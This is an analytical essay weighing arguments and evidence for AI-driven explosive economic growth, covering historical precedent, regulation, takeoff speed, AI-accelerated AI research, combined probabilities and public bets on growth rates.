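A common reply to people who find 30% growth absurd today is that someone in 1700 might have thought the same about a prediction of the growth to come. UK income per person grew by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652, and by about 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913, roughly 15 times faster.

Clancy thinks the comparison is misleading. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (2026), he points out that ten times an average growth rate of 0.07% is only 0.7%. Years with that much growth were fairly common before the Industrial Revolution, but years at ten times the modern average are much rarer. He therefore measures the acceleration against normal year-to-year variation in growth. By that standard, a comparable jump today would take growth in the leading economies to about 2.8%.

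This weakens the precedent as a reply to people who find explosive growth hard to believe, since people in 1700 had at least seen single years of fast growth. But it is much less useful for forecasting, because the ups and downs of a pre-industrial economy have no obvious bearing on how much machines that replace labor could produce.

*Explosive growth from substitution* argues that the Industrial Revolution plausibly took off because new technology let people substitute other inputs for land, which had been the main constraint on production. If so, replacing labor with AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution more closely than electrification did. But the essay finds that we can learn little from current data about how close such a change is.

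Besiroglu goes further in the debate and calls acceleration on this scale "something of a historical norm". The evidence for that is thin. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines several sets of estimates of pre-modern growth, including archaeological ones, and finds very little support for a long, steady acceleration. The only acceleration it identifies with confidence is the one in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. One well-documented acceleration shows that growth can change dramatically, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens.

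### Five assumptions, and who buys the output

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep exploding but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They advise readers to first ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate. Doubling incomes in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold increase takes 16.6%. By the same arithmetic, the paper's 8-fold rise spread over 15 years would be about 15% a year, which is well short of explosive growth.

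They accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion, but argue that it depends on five assumptions that must all hold:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI produces.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

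The second is the Baumol effect again, since spending tends to shift toward whatever stays scarce. The fifth is not strictly necessary, since the paper's model of a growing AI workforce works without it. The first matters most over a period as short as 15 years. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so they could be right about the 2030s without contradicting Erdil and Besiroglu's claim about the century.

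Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation also raises the problem of finding buyers. One version of the worry is that people will run out of things to want. Erdil and Besiroglu's point about raising everyone to the living standard of the richest is a good reply, since most of the world is far below it. But there could still be too few buyers if people who have lost their wages can't pay for what they want.

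In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas examines that second version. He concludes that displaced workers' lost spending could push AI-driven growth toward the low end of current forecasts, but that the economy would shrink only under extreme assumptions. One remedy he suggests is a sovereign wealth fund that gives people a stake in the growing share of income going to capital.

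Owners of capital can also spend that income themselves or invest it in more machines and AI workers. In the paper's main case, investment takes a fifth of output, so even when owners reinvest eagerly, four-fifths is left for consumption.

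## Regulation, speed of automation and the overall odds

A shortage of human nurses or therapists would slow an AI boom. Governments could also slow one deliberately, or spread it over so many years that growth never becomes explosive.

### Bans, permits and licenses

Erdil and Besiroglu think the regulation objection is more plausible than it was a decade ago, because training an advanced AI system takes a huge number of chips, which are hard to hide. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, bar AI from some kinds of work unless a person supervises it, or interpret copyright law so strictly that developers run short of data. A few frightening failures might persuade them to do so.

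To prevent explosive growth, though, such restrictions would have to hold nearly everywhere for decades, and any country that did without them could gain enormous wealth and perhaps a decisive military advantage. Restrictions covering half the world economy might not be enough. If the other half grew by 40% a year while the restricted half grew by 3%, world growth would start at 21.5% and pass 30% in the fifth year, because the fast-growing half would soon produce most of the world's output.

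Limits on training also get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. In the 2023 debate with Clancy, Besiroglu said the cost of training was falling by roughly 60% a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $10,000 ten years later, and regulators would have to watch hobbyists as well as large companies. The price of using AI has fallen even faster. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold each year since 2023.

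Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that AI regulation will probably look more like nuclear arms control than like the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has had some success, but it hasn't stopped more countries from getting the bomb, because they value it so highly. They also point to England, which tried from the 1780s to stop skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and England had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

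England's bans were meant to keep the new machines from its rivals, and they left English mills free to use them. The failure of the bans is good evidence that a profitable technology is hard to contain, but it is weak evidence on whether governments can restrict its use at home.

Clancy's version of the objection needs no agreement between countries, because it rests on rules that already exist. A new drug needs clinical trials, a new building needs planning permission, and doctors, accountants and plumbers need licenses. Clancy expects governments to adapt these rules to AI eventually, but only through slow and messy democratic politics. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Explosive Growth Bet*, is blunter and asks how output could soar when it takes a decade to assemble the right building permits. He thinks the same kind of obstruction has strangled nuclear power. Caplan writes of output more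 than doubling in a year, though the bet requires a rise of only 30%.

Cheaper training does little to answer this objection. If the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, inspectors can check that the hospital complies, however little the AI costs. Besiroglu's better reply is that the potential gains would create powerful incentives to remove or bypass the rules. But repealing one rule achieves little while many others still hold output back, so the incentive becomes overwhelming only when few rules are left.

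Besiroglu also suggests, with regret, that AI could weaken democracy. Workers would lose bargaining power, governments could automate the suppression of protest, and the people profiting from AI could shape the rules. Clancy answers that Besiroglu is assuming AI has already become very powerful, which is part of what they disagree about.

Developers' behavior in 2026 fits the view that rivalry limits coordination. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, let METR staff spend eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up its research. METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

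"Unlikely" seems the right rating for a lasting worldwide ban. Ordinary permits and licenses are much more likely to be an obstacle, mainly by delaying automation.

### How slow is too slow?

A long enough delay can prevent explosive growth even if output eventually rises enormously. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold rise spread evenly over 80 years, which is about 12% a year. For growth to average 30%, the same rise would have to happen within about 35 years.

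Takeoff speed is how quickly the world goes from AI with a noticeable economic effect to AI that can do nearly all work. Erdil and Besiroglu think this transition would take about 30 to 40 years at most. In the detailed forecasts they find, full automation requires at most ten billion times as much training computation as AI with the first noticeable effects.

If computing prices and software efficiency keep improving at the rates the paper cites, a fixed budget would become ten billion times more effective in 19 to 29 years. Growing budgets would shorten that time. However, the software efficiency figures come from image recognition, and nobody knows whether such trends would last through a ten-billion-fold improvement.

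A more basic problem is that this calculation measures what AI can do, while growth depends on what people use it for. Anton Korinek, who now leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, makes this point in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Clancy adds that many processes take time however much intelligence is available. Crops have to grow, diseases have to progress, and an AI may have to learn some jobs as slowly as a human apprentice because the data arrives no faster.

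Besiroglu replies that a richer world could run many experiments at once. Engineers could launch a hundred rocket designs instead of launching one, watching it explode and trying again the next year. Simulations could replace some tests altogether. This would shorten a long series of experiments but not any single one, so if doctors need five years of data on a drug's side effects, collecting it would still take five years.

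Erdil and Besiroglu also reply that bottlenecks delay most of the growth until AI takes over the last tasks holding output back.

Suppose AI takes over 2.5% of all tasks each year for 40 years and does a hundred times as much of each as people did. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and displaced workers find no other work, output only doubles in the first 20 years, growing about 3.5% a year. Annual growth is still just under 30% in year 37, then rises to 42%, 71% and 247% in the last three years.

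This result is sensitive to the assumptions. If humans keep doing the last tenth of tasks, growth peaks at 23%, too low to count as explosive. If displaced workers move into the remaining human tasks, output rises sooner and more smoothly, and growth peaks at 28%, which is also too low. If workers move in the same way but the takeoff takes 30 years instead of 40, growth peaks at 39%. Delayed gains are therefore a good reply only if automation is complete, and even then, whether growth counts as explosive can depend on a decade's difference in the length of the takeoff.

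### Does acceleration start with AI research?

Takeoff could be much faster if AI first improved AI. In the usual version of this story, AI systems take over AI research, rapidly become more capable, and then transform the rest of the economy. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* describes this as an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial one.

Erdil and Matthew Barnett rejected this order of events in their Epoch AI essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They estimate that research and development (R&D) accounted for only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in US labor productivity between 1988 and 2022. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs.

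They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that just six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The rest involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. By the time AI could do all this, they argue, it would already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs.

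Erdil and Barnett argue that AI research is no exception, even though so much of it happens on computers, because researchers need computing power for experiments as well as good ideas. If they can't easily replace one with the other, progress will stall until someone builds more chips. Erdil and Barnett cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing. If the same figure held for AI research, and ideas and experiments started out equally important, even unlimited research effort would speed up progress only about fivefold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

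The essay also weakens part of the 2023 paper. The paper's first model uses an estimate of research returns, 0.32, from a study that attributes all growth in total factor productivity to research. Erdil and Barnett call that assumption "unsupported." They still expect increasing returns, and growth perhaps ten times faster than today's, but they now attribute more of this to capital investment and to what firms learn through experience.

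In 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu launched Mechanize with Barnett, a startup that aims at "completely automating labor" and predicts "explosive economic growth" as a result, according to Fortune. They now have a financial interest in the idea of explosive growth, which they judged about as likely as not in their paper. This is a reason to treat the company's forecast as partly a sales pitch, though it doesn't weaken their earlier arguments.

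METR's findings are some evidence against the claim that AI will automate ordinary jobs before AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Meanwhile, the effects on the US labor market have been fairly small, so AI has sped up AI research considerably before replacing much ordinary work.

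The size of the speedup is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for METR's main estimate. Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

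Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It is far from certain that the acceleration will compound. A doubling is well within the fivefold limit in the example above, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the process later. People also still do part of the research, so Erdil and Barnett could still be right that AI will take over most routine jobs before it does all of a researcher's work.

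Either route could lead to the labor-replacing AI that the paper assumes. The research route would probably be faster, leaving less time for growth to spread out. Broad automation would be more visible, and Erdil and Barnett expect waves of job losses to change public opinion well before growth explodes. If they are right, voters will have time and a motive to demand the restrictions that the 2023 paper considers unlikely to succeed.

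### Combining the nine verdicts

Erdil and Besiroglu gave five objections a 10% to 33% chance of succeeding and four a 1% to 10% chance. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them succeeded would be 57% using the bottom of every range, 24% using the midpoints and 9% using the top. The midpoint figure is well below the paper's overall estimate of "about as likely as not."

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent, because several depend on how much a vast number of capable AI workers could achieve. If these workers can achieve a great deal, they will find ways around scarce land or slow research, and governments will find restrictions very expensive. If they prove disappointing, investment will be lower, automation will be slower and regulation will cost less. The objections would therefore tend to succeed or fail together, which makes it more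 likely that all of them fail than if they were independent.

To see how much this matters, suppose there is an even chance that AI workers prove extremely useful, and that each of the five larger objections has a 3% chance of succeeding if they do and a 40% chance if they don't. Each objection's average chance is still 21.5%, the midpoint of the paper's range for it. But the chance that all nine objections fail rises from 24% to 37%, which is within the paper's range of 33% to 66%. If the objections overlapped as much as possible, that chance would be about 79%.

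This calculation misses the combined effect of many small obstacles. Clancy doesn't think any single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but he expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to do so together. Suppose AI would otherwise produce growth of 50% a year, and regulation, slow construction and unreliable AI each reduce the rate by a fifth. Any one of them leaves growth at 40%, and any two leave it at 32%. All three reduce it to about 26%, which is too slow to count as explosive. Someone who assessed each obstacle separately would correctly conclude that none prevents explosive growth on its own, but would miss that together they do.

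Both arguments are sound. Correlation can raise the combined odds into the paper's range, but judging each obstacle separately misses cases where several modest ones add up, and counting those cases lowers the odds. A figure near the bottom of that range therefore seems easier to defend than even odds.

Erdil and Besiroglu call any probability of explosive growth below 20% "unreasonably low," given AI that can do most or all tasks. This is a much stronger claim than Epoch AI's later assessment of skeptics, which gives a probability below 1% as its example of extreme skepticism. Their claim also seems to rule out the 10% to 20% chance that Clancy gave in the debate, where Besiroglu gave 65%.

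But Clancy and Besiroglu's debate defined explosive growth differently from the paper, as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy took this to mean growth of about 20% a year in output per person, enough to multiply it sixfold in ten years. The paper requires one year of growth above 30%. A short boom could meet only the paper's test, while a decade of growth at 25% could meet only the debate's. Clancy could consistently consider the paper's event more likely than the debate's, so his probability for it may not be below the paper's minimum. Besiroglu ended the debate by saying that any probability between 25% and 75% was a reasonable balance of the evidence.

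### Bets and forecasts

In 2023 Barnett bet Ted Sanders that gross world product or world energy consumption would exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak by January 1, 2043. Barnett staked $1,000 of shares against Sanders's $4,000. He made a similar bet with Caplan, $500 against $2,000, that counts only gross world product. Caplan explains that they set the stakes in shares because $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett turned out to be right.

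A larger bet followed in August 2026, when William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sided with Moll.

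| Forecast or bet | What has to happen | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | One year of world growth above 30%, given labor-replacing AI | 2100 | 33% to 66% |
| Besiroglu in the debate | A decade of growth at ten times the past century's rate, given such AI | None | 65% |
| Clancy in the debate | The same | None | 10% to 20% |
| Barnett's bets | One year of world growth above 30% (or, with Sanders, the same rise in energy use) | Start of 2043 | Breaks even at 20% |
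| The August 2026 bet | US output per person 15% above its previous peak | End of 2033 | Breaks even at 20% |

All of these bets break even at 20%, a figure one side considers too low and the other too high, so it isn't a consensus forecast. Moll, whose essay with Imas called growth above 10% extremely unlikely over this period, presumably puts the probability far lower. The bets also include the chance that labor-replacing AI doesn't arrive in time, so they can't directly test the paper's conditional estimate. And money is worth less to people who have become much richer, so someone who bets on a boom at these odds may think it considerably more likely than 20%.

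In a survey of economic experts that Clancy and Besiroglu cite in their debate, 20% thought that AI developed over the next ten years would affect growth more than the internet had, and 61% were uncertain.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, offer three scenarios for the US economy without saying how likely each is. By 2030, output is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. They also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected AI to be able to do and how widely people would use it. When they put the median answers into their model, the result was close to the substantial scenario.

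In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. That growth rate is only half the paper's threshold, but the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and much of the feedback from AI research. Growth of 15% would also make the August bet very close, since output per person grows a little more slowly than total output when the population is rising.

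Actual growth is far below these rates. NPR notes that 15% is more than seven times the current pace, which puts US growth at roughly 2% a year. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that official figures understate growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. It thinks the gap could reach 2 points by 2028, which would roughly equal current growth.
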